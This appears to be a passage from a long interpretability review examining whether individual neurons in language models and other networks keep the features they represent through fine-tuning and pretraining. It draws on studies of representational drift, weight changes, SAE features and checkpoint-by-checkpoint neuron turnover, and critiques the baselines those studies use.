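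If the neurons had turned completely to the new feature, their cosine with the old one would have been 0.3, the cosine between the two features. In 1,024 dimensions, that is almost 10 standard deviations above the random-direction baseline. So a neuron could switch completely to a related feature, say from dogs to wolves, and still pass a test that compares its alignment with dogs to that of random directions.

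Standard fine-tuning of language models fits neither case exactly, because its inputs are neither confined to one task's subspace nor spread equally over all directions. But the results suggest the testable prediction that a dog neuron is more likely to lose its alignment from training on wolves or pets than from training on unrelated subjects.

How strongly a network represents a feature may also matter. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues trained small networks on a sequence of tasks built from known features, while replaying some old examples. Features faded fastest when they were weakly represented and overlapped strongly with others. Strongly represented features were more resistant to fading, even when they overlapped. Strength here is the length of a feature's activation vector, so a feature could keep its strength and still move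 to other neurons.

### Drift from gradient noise

Neurons can also change when the network has nothing left to learn. Neuroscientists observed that which neurons respond to a smell or a place can change over weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same, and called this representational drift. Artificial networks can drift because many different settings of their weights produce the same output.

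Pashakhanloo and Koulakov mathematically analyzed a linear network with one hidden layer that has to reproduce its input. As in the linear block described earlier, one can rotate the hidden layer without changing the output. A penalty on large weights doesn't prevent such rotations, because they leave the overall size of the weights unchanged.

The drift comes from training on one example at a time. Each example pushes the weights slightly away from the set of best solutions, and the average gradient pulls them back. While they are away from this set, individual gradients also push them sideways along it. Nothing reverses the sideways steps, so they add up to a random walk. For normally distributed inputs in n dimensions and a small penalty γ, a representation drifts at a rate of about

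η³ γ⁴ (n − 1)(n + 2) / 16,

where the rate is half the average squared angle per step. This leads to two predictions.

Drift should grow with the cube of the learning rate η, so doubling η makes it eight times as fast. Two of the three factors of η come from the squared size of the sideways steps, and the third comes from how far the weights deviate from the best solutions. At a low learning rate of η = 0.005, with γ = 0.04 and n = 10, a representation would take more than 2 billion steps to turn by a typical angle of 6 degrees. These numbers do not carry over to language models, but they give some reason to expect more noise-driven drift in long pretraining than in a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate.

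The exponent is also specific to this kind of noise. In his later work, Pashakhanloo explains that the rate grows with η² if the sideways pushes do not vanish at the best solutions. If noise with a variance proportional to η is added directly to the weights, the rate is proportional to η.

Representations of frequent inputs should also drift more slowly. If one input makes up half of all examples, the formula for networks with many input dimensions predicts that its representation will drift at 46 percent of the rate of the others. Training corrects errors on frequent inputs more often, which helps keep their representations in place. *Representational drift in a code model* later compared both predictions with measurements from a real language model during pretraining.

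If a feature is absent from the fine-tuning data, the frequency result suggests that its representation should drift faster, whereas a ReLU neuron that never fires should not change at all. These predictions differ because the frequency result comes from a linear network, where units are never switched off for a whole class of inputs. A polysemantic dog neuron in a language model may be closer to the linear case, because other inputs keep changing its weights and, without dog texts, nothing corrects the effect on its response to dogs.

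Nonlinear networks can drift too, even though a nonlinearity removes most of the freedom to rotate. Pashakhanloo trained a ReLU network to report a position on a ring while ignoring irrelevant noise in its input. Each hidden neuron came to respond to one part of the ring. With further training, the neurons swapped the parts they responded to, although the similarities between the representations of different positions stayed stable. The drift was faster when the noise varied more. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* found that the responses of four ReLU neurons also kept drifting without settling on one solution. However, both tasks involve a circle, so the neurons' preferred positions can shift around it without harming performance. A feature like "dog" may not allow the same freedom.

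Drift may also tend in one direction. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, a network trained on spatial navigation first learned the task quickly, then slowly moved towards sparser activity that carried more information about location. Further training of this kind might make single neurons match features better, so a change in a neuron's score does not necessarily mean its alignment got worse.

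In all these cases, the network's output can stay accurate only if later weights adjust to the changes. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* tested this by freezing a network's output weights while the hidden weights drifted at random without further learning. The network's errors grew, but they stayed small in one that kept training all its weights. A monitor that reads neuron 1,442 with fixed weights is like the frozen output layer, so it can become less accurate even while the model performs as well as before.

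## Results from fine-tuned networks

No published study appears to have tracked specific neurons through fine-tuning and compared them with both a feature direction and random directions. The closest studies measured parts of this, such as whether a unit kept its label, how far its weights moved, or whether the same neurons still stood out for a task. They mostly found that fine-tuning preserved much of what they measured. But a neuron can keep its label just because its weights barely changed, and few of the studies included a baseline that would reveal this.

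### Image classifiers that switched tasks

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) provided the earliest evidence in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, which extended the detector test described above to fine-tuning. They started with two versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One had learned to recognise objects from the ImageNet dataset, and the other scenes, such as pastures, from the Places dataset. They fine-tuned each version on the other's task and compared the labels of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer before and after.

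A unit counted as active where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. Its score for each of 1,197 concepts was the area its active region shared with the concept, divided by the total area the two covered. The highest-scoring concept became the unit's label.

When the ImageNet network was fine-tuned on Places, 139 of the 256 units (54 percent) kept their concept. When the Places network was fine-tuned on ImageNet, 135 units (53 percent) did. Among the units that changed, two that had detected dogs came to detect horses and cows, which appear in many Places scenes, and a unit for white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed in the first network by what their old and new concepts had in common: a similar shape for 47 units, a similar texture for 31, similar colours for 18, a similar type of object for 13, and no clear similarity for 8.

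Chance is very unlikely to produce 54 percent agreement when there are so many concepts to choose from. The sorting is weaker evidence, because many unrelated concepts share a shape, texture or colour, and Zhou and colleagues gave no figure for randomly paired concepts.

The labels are also unstable. The white-dog unit's label changed to "white" and then "crystalline" before it finally became "waterfalls". Each label is the highest-scoring of 1,197 candidates, so it can change when the top two scores are almost equal and stay the same when the top score falls a lot. Reporting the scores would have been more informative.

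Zhou and colleagues used random rotations only on networks trained from scratch. Rotating the layer of a Places network cut the number of concepts with a detector by 80 percent. During fine-tuning from ImageNet to Places, the number of object concepts with a detector first fell and then rose, while from Places to ImageNet it slowly declined. Rotating the layer at each stage of fine-tuning could have helped explain the declines. A loss of detectors on the original axes alone would probably mean that the concepts had moved off those axes, while a loss on the rotated axes as well could mean that the network represented those concepts less clearly in every direction.

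### The top tokens of Llama's neurons

Davies made a similar comparison in a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, covering every MLP neuron rather than just those in one layer. As described earlier, Davies passed each neuron's up-projection weights through the model's last layer, which holds one vector for each of 128,256 tokens, and recorded the highest-scoring token. The top token was the same in the original and Instruct models for 75.4 percent of the 458,752 neurons, including the dog neuron.

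Davies then tested whether the dog neuron still affected the chat model's answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the unmodified Instruct model chose elephants, cats, dogs or sloths. With the neuron's output held at 145, it always talked about dogs. The method worked less well for rarer concepts. Davies searched for a "Dumbledore" neuron but found a more general "wizard" neuron. Holding that neuron's output high made the chat model name wizards as its favourite character, but never Dumbledore. Davies did find a neuron for Sherlock Holmes.

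The top token comes from a neuron's incoming weights, while clamping tests only its outgoing weights. So neuron 1,442 can still push the chat model towards "dog", and one of its two incoming weight vectors still points towards that word. Davies did not measure whether the neuron activates on text about dogs. Davies also did not compare it with other neurons clamped at 145, a value that Davies describes as arbitrarily high.

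A neuron's top token can be misleading on its own. The "California" neuron pushes the model towards "California" when its output is strongly negative, which in a gated neuron usually happens when the gate is open and the residual vector points away from the up-projection weights. On ordinary text, this neuron may therefore suppress "California" when the residual stream already points towards that word. Labelling neurons by their top tokens would give it the same label as a neuron with the opposite effect.

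### How far the weights moved

Whether 75.4 percent is high depends on the baseline. Two unrelated neurons would rarely share a top token, unless a few tokens rank first for a large share of the neurons. Shuffling the Instruct model's neurons within each layer and counting the matches again would test this. A random weight change of the same size would be a more important comparison, because a neuron and its fine-tuned version are already related. Davies did not report how much the weights had changed.

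*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares the original and chat versions of several models. For each transformer block, it divides the size of the weight change by the size of the original weights. This ratio is the ε of the random-change formula in the previous section, averaged over the block. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.045. All 291 of the model's weight tensors changed, but a neuron with an average change would turn by only about 2.6 degrees.

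We can use this figure to build the missing baseline. If a neuron has random weights, its top token is meaningless, and its scores for the 128,256 tokens behave roughly like independent draws from a normal distribution. The highest score is typically about 0.2 standard deviations above the second highest. A random change with ε = 0.045 shifts the gap between two tokens by about 0.045 × √2, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little to close most gaps.

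| Random change in the neuron's weights, ε | Angle by which the neuron turns | Chance that a meaningless top token stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 2.6° | 89 percent |
| 0.105 | 6° | 75 percent |

If the token vectors in the last layer also changed by 4.5 percent, the first figure would fall to about 84 percent. Real token vectors are not independent, so these numbers are rough. Still, neurons that represent nothing could keep their top tokens at least as often as Davies's neurons did, so the 75.4 percent figure does not show that fine-tuning protected the neurons' features.

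It also does not show that a quarter of the neurons lost their features. A random turn of 6 degrees can change a quarter of the top tokens, but as calculated above, it would hardly lower a cosine of 0.30 with the dog direction. A neuron's top token could also change from "dog" to "puppy" with little change in meaning. The observed agreement may be lower than 84 or 89 percent because the up-projection weights changed more than the block average, or because the updates were concentrated in the same directions as the token vectors.

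The small weight change also limits how much the fixed-target weight cosine can fall. Suppose a neuron starts with a cosine of 0.30 and turns by 2.6 degrees. Even if it turns directly away from the dog direction, its cosine falls only to 0.257, which is still 16 standard deviations above the random-direction baseline. Fine-tuning could therefore hardly have removed a match this strong between an average neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and a fixed direction.

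But an average can hide neurons that changed much more. If 1 percent of a block's neurons accounted for the entire change, each would have ε = 0.45 and would turn by about 24 degrees. The size of the change also varies by model. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* gives mean ratios of 0.006 for Mistral v0.3 and 0.110 to 0.156 for the Llama 3.2 models, and suggests that heavier use of reinforcement learning from human feedback explains the larger changes. Even a ratio of 0.156 corresponds to a turn of about 9 degrees.

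Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons, to produce less toxic text. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely relative to the other, and stopped after about 6,000 pairs. Every parameter vector kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, including the incoming and outgoing weights of the neurons that most promoted toxic words.

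A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a rotation of about 8 degrees. At worst, this would lower a neuron's cosine with a fixed direction from 0.30 to 0.16. In GPT-2 medium's residual stream, which has 1,024 dimensions, 0.16 is still about 5 standard deviations above the random-direction baseline. Lee and colleagues suspect that the weights moved so little because DPO penalises departures from the original model's behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so it may change some weights more.

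*H-Neurons* (2025) comes closer to a proper control because it ranks neurons by how much their weights changed between the original and chat versions of a model. It identifies neurons whose activity predicts whether the chat model will give a false answer, and their ranking indicates that fine-tuning changed them unusually little. Classifiers trained on these neurons in the chat models also worked on the original models, so the neurons' responses also carried over.

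However, long incoming weight vectors or rare firing on the fine-tuning data could also explain these ranks, so the matched control neurons described above are still needed. In addition, the neurons were selected in the chat models, so the sample would exclude any that predicted false answers before fine-tuning but stopped doing so afterward.

### Neurons selected for a task

Other studies select the most relevant neurons separately in each model and count how many appear in both selections. This can detect changes in the neurons' responses that the weights alone would not show, but the selection adds noise.

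*Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) selected neurons that respond to particular kinds of instruction, such as writing code or summarising a text. It compared the sets selected before and after fine-tuning using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was 0.56 to 0.62 in the LLaMA-7B series. Fine-tuning also added neurons to the sets, and in LLaMA-2-7B these were mainly in early and late layers.

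Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, found much less overlap, with original and chat models sharing only 12 to 29 percent of their top 200 neurons for capital cities and subject-verb agreement. They selected neurons by mean activation difference, a method that failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues described earlier. Outside their main experiment, they used only 8 positive and 8 negative prompts. With so few prompts, two selections from the same unchanged model might also differ a lot.

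*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) selected small sets of neurons that predict false answers in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and in MedGemma 4B, its medical counterpart. Of the 13 distinct neurons selected across the two models, 3 were in both sets. If the sets had been picked at random from the 348,160 candidates, the probability of this much overlap would be about 4 in 10 trillion.

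However, the two neuron sets also came from different questions, with general trivia (TriviaQA) used for Gemma and biomedical questions (BioASQ) for MedGemma. Within Gemma, the sets from TriviaQA and BioASQ shared 4 neurons. To compare the studies, the table converts each result to the average share of one set that also appears in the other.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Average share in common |
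|---|---|---|
| Instruction neurons, LLaMA-7B series, before and after fine-tuning | 0.56–0.62 | 72–77 percent |
| Top 200 neurons for capitals and verb agreement, original and chat models | 0.06–0.17 | 12–29 percent |
| Gemma on trivia, MedGemma on biomedical questions | 0.231 | 38 percent |
| Gemma on trivia and on biomedical questions | 0.286 | 44 percent |
| Gemma on two sets of general questions | 0.077 | 14 percent |

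The difference between Gemma and MedGemma is about as large as the difference between two question sets within Gemma. With sets of about eight neurons, the shares of 38 and 44 percent differ by roughly one neuron. This experiment gives no clear sign that MedGemma uses different neurons. But two sets of general questions shared only one neuron within the same model, so the method may be too unstable to detect such a change.

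Random selection is a suitable baseline for showing that two sets of neurons are related, but estimating how much fine-tuning changed them also requires a noise ceiling, which is the overlap between repeated selections from the original model. An overlap of 75 percent after fine-tuning would mean that little had changed if the ceiling were 80 percent, but that about a quarter of the neurons had been replaced if it were 99 percent. None of the three studies appears to have repeated its selection on new texts of the same kind before measuring the effect of fine-tuning.

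*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested the same neurons in each version of a model instead of selecting new ones for each. It found 3 neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 7 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that the models could not function without. Setting the 3 Qwen neurons to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from single digits to tens of thousands. The same neurons were critical in the original model and other variants.

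This is strong evidence that a few neurons keep an important function, but it does not link them to any feature. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* attributes their stability to the architecture. But the variants within a family also start from closely related weights, which could explain the result equally well. Testing networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights would separate these explanations.

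### Stable activations and changing features

Research on activations and SAE features doesn't track units, but it can show whether the feature directions to which neurons align have changed.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* began with Gemma 3 1B IT, a model that had already had chat training. It fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. It then fed 100 test examples per task (13 for tool calling) to the original and fine-tuned models, and compared the resulting activations, token by token. It also passed both sets of activations through an SAE for the original model, with 262,144 features. The largest differences were in layer 22 of 26:

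| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Cosine between activations | Cosine between SAE feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

An activation cosine of 0.96 could occur even if fine-tuning completely changed the part of the activations that depends on the text. Suppose every activation consists of a part of length 10 that is the same for all texts and a part of length 2 that depends on the text. If fine-tuning turned the second part by 90 degrees, the cosine between the old and new activations would still be 100/104, or 0.96. The study does not include a simple baseline, such as the cosine between the original model's activations for different texts.

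Individual units can also change a lot while overall similarity stays high. Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 residual coordinates. If they all had the same magnitude, setting 90 of them to zero would give a cosine of 0.96 with the original vector. In practice a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, so even more of the small ones could change at the same cosine. Testing whether particular coordinates still follow a feature requires measuring them individually, which the saved activations would allow.

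The low SAE cosines are also inconclusive, because SAE features switch off completely below a threshold. A small change in the activation can therefore turn many of them on or off. We can't tell how much of the drop to 0.557 is specific to fine-tuning without comparing it to the drop caused by moving the activations equally far in random directions with realistic covariance.

The study also reports which features "flip" between on and off when the original activations are pushed by one standard deviation along each of the main directions in which fine-tuning moved them. It does not directly count flips between the two models. For directions that cause unusually many flips, it examines the ten features that flip most often. After training on logical inference, four of the ten features examined at layer 22 concerned computer code, although the task involves no code.

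The small samples also undermine the study's claim that safety training mostly disrupts early layers. The study lists 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but it counts ten for each unusual direction, and there are three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the totals don't measure how many features flipped.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the original versions of two Gemma 2, two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models, then applied them to the chat versions. Moving from ordinary web text to chat conversations increased the reconstruction error by about 5 percent, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. SAEs trained directly on the chat models were only about 9 percent better. The original feature directions therefore still describe the chat models' activations fairly well, which somewhat supports using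 a fixed target when scoring a neuron.

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active. They call this drift, although elsewhere the word usually refers to changes in which neurons represent something. They ran the same web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and kept only the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two versions, roughly 13 to 17 percent of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, the Jaccard index between the two sets of active features was 0.1 to 0.5. Since the SAE allows 100 active features per token, the two versions shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

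The overlap is far above the 0.15 features that two random sets of 100 out of 65,536 would share on average. But Galichin and colleagues chose the tokens because their activations had changed a lot, so some loss of overlap was inevitable. A random change of the same size might have replaced just as many features. They also found that the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B shared only 5 of the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless instructions. The two models received the instructions in different formats, which could explain part of that difference.

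These results suggest one way earlier layers could change a neuron's responses without changing its weight cosine. If fine-tuning caused activity along the dog direction in other contexts, such as when a user asks about pets in general, a dog neuron would become active there too. The SAE results make this plausible but don't show that it happens, because no one measured the neurons' responses.

The choice of text can also hide such changes. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B. Their activations at the same depth were similar on web text, but their later layers differed on prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. A researcher who tested a dog neuron only on encyclopedia articles might therefore miss a change that appears when someone talks to the chat model about dogs. Neuron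 1,442 is in a late layer (26 of 32), so the same could happen with it if Llama behaves like Gemma.

### Changes that recur across fine-tuning runs

Comparing one original model with one chat model also doesn't show whether another fine-tuning run would have changed the same things. Preliminary evidence from SAE features suggests that it often would. In both a Llama and a Qwen model, three fine-tuning runs on bad medical advice that differed only in random seed changed many of the same features. Of the 200 features that changed most in each run, all three runs shared 145 in the Llama model and 158 in the Qwen model. Agreement was higher when the comparison allowed for small differences in ranking, with between 93 and 100 percent of one run's top 100 features appearing in another's top 200.

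This suggests that the training data, rather than the random order of examples, determined most of the largest feature changes. The same may not be true of neurons, because many different sets of small weight changes can move the activations in the same direction. Two runs could therefore change the same SAE feature through different neurons. One could test this by comparing each neuron's weight changes between runs, using the cosine described in the previous section.

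The agreement may also be higher than it would be after ordinary chat training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, including bad medical advice, false facts about baking and a word-guessing game. Even on unrelated web text, the average difference between the original and fine-tuned activations over the first five tokens revealed the subject of the training. For example, adding this difference to a baking model's activations while it wrote a joke made it produce text about cakes. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the effect. The study therefore warns against treating narrow fine-tuning as a stand-in for chat training.

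A shift that is the same for every text adds a constant to each residual coordinate. This leaves the coordinate's label correlation unchanged, because correlation subtracts the mean. For an MLP neuron, the shift works like a change in the constant term b, before the nonlinearity. A GPT-2 neuron that used to fire only on dogs might also fire on cats, or stop firing altogether, without any change in its own weights. In a narrowly fine-tuned model, the residual coordinates could therefore keep their label correlations while many MLP neurons lost theirs.

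## Results from long training runs

Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, the long first training of a language model. Comparing two of these checkpoints is much like comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, because the neurons keep their positions in both cases. However, fine-tuning usually takes far fewer steps than pretraining, at a lower learning rate. OpenCoder-1.5B, the code model described earlier, trained for about 485,000 steps on 2 trillion tokens, almost all at a constant learning rate of 0.0003. Fine-tuning also tends to introduce a new kind of text, while pretraining mostly continues with the same mixture.

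In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, applied the same measure to both kinds of training. They scored how much each neuron contributes to its block's output on a given kind of text, such as medicine or code, and then compared the neurons' rankings between checkpoints.

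| Comparison | Rank correlation between neurons' scores |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring pretraining checkpoints | 0.94 in OLMoE, 0.84 in OpenMoE |
| First and last pretraining checkpoints | 0.34 in OLMoE, 0.45 in OpenMoE |
| Before and after fine-tuning on example answers | 0.97 in OLMoE, 0.85 in Instella |
| Neighbouring checkpoints in later post-training | Above 0.99 in OLMoE and Instella |

Fine-tuning on example answers changed the ranking about as much as a single interval between pretraining checkpoints, and later post-training hardly changed it. Pretraining as a whole changed it far more. The intervals vary in length, so the table does not show how much the ranking changed per step. The score measures how much a neuron contributes, regardless of what it responds to, so a neuron that switched from responding to dogs to responding to cats could keep its rank.

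### From drifting brains to a code model

The term representational drift comes from neuroscience. *Representational drift in a code model* describes reports of drift in the parietal cortex in 2017 and in the olfactory cortex, which processes smells, in 2021. Other work found that researchers could still read information about the animal's task from the changing population of neurons. Drift in this sense means that behaviour stays stable and the information stays readable while the neurons that carry it change. All three properties are easier to test in a language model, where a researcher can record every neuron and remove any of them.

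Wilam looked for the same combination in OpenCoder-1.5B, using 35 pretraining checkpoints from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The study covers 169 Python constructs, which are either pieces of grammar, such as the "for" loop, or built-in names, such as "len". Wilam had predicted that most constructs would settle on a fixed set of neurons before pretraining ended.

Wilam measured each construct with the kind of profile described earlier, using 720 prompts with the construct and 720 with the same word in another role. It first scaled each neuron's activations by their usual spread. The profile is therefore a difference-of-means direction in the scaled activation space, and each neuron's entry is its coordinate in that direction. The carriers are again the 5 percent of neurons (7,373) with the largest entries.

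The noise ceiling for these sets is an overlap of about 84 percent, and the chance level is 5 percent.

### Stable behaviour with changing neurons

For 16 of the constructs, Python's grammar largely determines the next token at certain positions. For example, a colon has to follow "for x in y". Wilam measured the model's loss at these positions in 24 series. The loss had stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4 percent of the way through training. It then stayed flat in 20 of the series and rose in the other 4.

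The set of carriers continued to change. The table gives the median share of a construct's carriers that were no longer carriers at the later of two checkpoints, after subtracting the 16 percent due to noise.

| Distance between the checkpoints | Period covered | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4 to 84 billion tokens | 54 percent | 19 percent |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | 84 billion to 2 trillion tokens | 40 percent | 30 percent |
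| 50,000–100,000 steps | 84 billion to 2 trillion tokens | 53 percent | 35 percent |

The change slowed at every distance, but no construct's set stopped changing, so the prediction was wrong. To check that the test could detect settling, Wilam inserted artificial cases of it into the data. The test detected 99 percent of the abrupt cases at any point from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It detected gradual cases only if they happened before about 500 billion tokens, so some constructs may have been slowly settling near the end.

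In an earlier version of the test, 12 constructs seemed to settle at 1.5 trillion tokens. This was an error, because the last checkpoints could only be compared with close neighbours, and sets from nearby checkpoints always overlap more. Wilam then made the rule stricter, which also makes it easier to conclude that nothing settled. But the table does not depend on that rule, and its last readings are still well above the noise.

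How much of the original match remained? For the constructs with a measurable old set, about 14 percent of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training. Part of this overlap would occur by chance, and even an unchanged network would only reach 84 percent. As a share of the possible overlap above chance, the result is

(0.14 − 0.05) / (0.84 − 0.05) = 0.11, or 11 percent.

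Using the lower ceiling of 74 percent, which also varies the code patterns, gives 13 percent. The choice of chance level matters more. Two different constructs typically share 13 percent of their carriers, because some neurons respond to many pieces of grammar. Raising the chance level from 5 percent to 13 percent leaves only about 1 percent. This is probably too strict, since sets for different constructs are likely to overlap less when they come from distant checkpoints. Either way, most neurons that qualified as carriers at 84 billion tokens later stopped qualifying.

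The cut at 5 percent makes the change look somewhat larger than it is. Wilam also compared whole profiles. Over 50,000 to 100,000 steps late in training, their cosine similarity fell by 0.24 more than noise would explain. Two measurements of the same checkpoint have a cosine of about 0.98, so the old and new profiles have a cosine of about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. The same calculation gives a cosine of about 0.1 for the profiles of two different constructs. In 147,456 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.0026. The old profile would therefore pass any test against random directions, even though noise doesn't explain the replacement of about a third of the carriers.

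### Removing the old carriers

Wilam ran the removal test described earlier at three checkpoints. At 4 billion tokens, removing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.06 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) more than removing a random set did, across the 16 constructs. This median difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. An extra 0.40 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by a further third. The model thus came to depend more on its current carriers, while its performance at these positions stayed the same.

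In the final model, removing the old carriers, those identified at 84 billion tokens, had a smaller effect. It did 0.14 nats more damage than removing a random set, with a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.42. Wilam concludes that the function belongs to whichever neurons currently carry it. This seems right for the typical construct, but the interval is wide and based on only 14 constructs. For 4 of the 14, removing the old set did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets. By chance, this should happen for about 1 set in 321, so some old carriers probably still mattered.

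Random sets of neurons are also a weak control. Neurons that respond strongly to one construct may be important for Python in general, and removing them could do more damage for that reason alone. Removing the neurons that carry an unrelated construct instead could control for this.

The linear probes mentioned earlier had a median accuracy of at least 99.8 percent at all three trained checkpoints tested, so the information is available at each one. This does not imply that a probe trained at one checkpoint would still work at another, which someone monitoring neuron 1,442 would need to know.

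### Neurons that leave and return

A neuron that stops being a carrier often becomes one again. Wilam counted 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, and in 57 percent of them the neuron later returned to the same construct's set. Of matched neurons that were also outside the set then, only 17 percent later entered it. The median absence was 10,000 steps. Measurement noise caused few of the departures, since in 92.5 percent of them the neuron's entry fell by more than the difference between the two prompt sets.

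The full set of carriers never recurred. For 167 of the 169 constructs, each checkpoint's set was most similar to a neighbouring checkpoint's. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, from which training draws a changing sample.

Comparing a single neuron only before and after fine-tuning can therefore be misleading. If fine-tuning ended while the neuron was out of the set, a researcher would conclude that it had lost the feature, although further training might bring it back. Neurons can also keep responding to a construct after leaving its set. About a third of the neurons that left were still among the top 10 percent for the same construct.

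Carriers also aren't dedicated to one construct. Each of the 169 sets contains 5 percent of the neurons, so a neuron belongs to more than eight sets on average. A neuron that carries "for" loops in this sense is much less specific than what people usually mean by a "dog neuron."

Some of the change was a shift towards neurons representing a grammatical role instead of a particular token. For example, the tokeniser gives the keyword "for" one token when it is indented and another when it starts at the left margin. The overlap between the carriers for these two tokens rose from 44 percent of what the noise ceiling allows early in training to 59 percent by the end. Overlap grew for all 12 constructs with such a pair of tokens. A neuron that responds to the word "dog" might similarly come to respond to dogs in general, and a test that only uses texts with the word "dog" would miss this change.

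### How the weights moved

Wilam also measured how far the weights of one layer moved. With an optimiser such as Adam, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If successive steps were independent, D steps would move it by about

η√D.

Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights in layer 12 moved 0.65 times this distance early in training and 0.30 times this distance late in training. Successive steps partly cancelled each other, increasingly so as training went on.

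The carriers' weights moved as far, to within 1.4 percent, as those of random neurons in the same layer, so training neither protected the carriers' weights nor changed them unusually fast. This is a version of the control-neuron comparison proposed earlier, but it measures only distance, and the random neurons are not matched for activity or weight length.

The layer's weight matrices also grew by 81 to 89 percent during pretraining. Longer weight vectors turn more slowly, so this growth alone could almost halve the speed at which neurons turn. It may explain part of the slowdown in the carriers' turnover.

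The turnover in OpenCoder can't be used to estimate how many neurons would change in a short fine-tuning run, because such a run would move the weights less. Late in OpenCoder's pretraining, a typical weight moved by about 0.014 over 25,000 steps. In 1,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight would move by about 0.0003 if successive steps were independent, or 0.01 if they all moved it in the same direction.

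### Testing the theory of drift

The theory of noise-driven drift described earlier predicts that representations of frequent inputs change more slowly, so common constructs should keep more of their carriers from one checkpoint to the next. OpenCoder's training data are not public, so Wilam estimated how common each construct is from 253,398 other Python files. The rank correlation between estimated frequency and the share of carriers kept was close to zero, with a median of −0.07 across the 19 early checkpoints and −0.03 late in training.

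The theory also predicts faster drift at higher learning rates. OpenCoder's developers trained one branch of the model with a falling learning rate, and the carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly in that branch. But the developers changed the mix of training data at the same time, so it is unclear which change slowed the drift.

These results are evidence against applying the theory directly to a language model, but gradient noise could still be part of the cause. The theory describes a network that has nothing left to learn. OpenCoder had stopped improving at the positions tested, but its loss on its training data as a whole kept falling. Learning other things may have displaced some carriers, although Wilam found only weak evidence for this. Carriers turned over slightly more when other constructs' sets grew (rank correlation 0.09).

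Wilam favours the explanation that many sets of neurons can perform the same function and that training moves the network between them. This fits the stable loss and the returning neurons, but it is hard to refute because it does not predict how fast the neurons carrying the feature should change. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.

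All these findings come from one training run of one model, tested on artificial Python prompts. The results on loss and removal cover only 16 constructs. Other studies followed different models and got quite different results.

### A small circuit that mostly lasted

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked subject-verb agreement through the pretraining of Pythia-1B and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M. They used sentences with another noun between the subject and verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet are". The models learned to choose the correct verb within about the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps.

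At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons by how much each one supported the correct verb when the model processed the subject. They then took the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Copying in activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, such as "The key to the cabinet", had to produce at least half the effect of changing the subject itself. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B.

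| Training step | Neurons in the group | Also in the previous group |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 |

Once the circuit had become small, its neurons mostly stayed in it. Of its 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still there at the end. Two random groups of these sizes would almost never share even one of the model's 131,072 MLP neurons.

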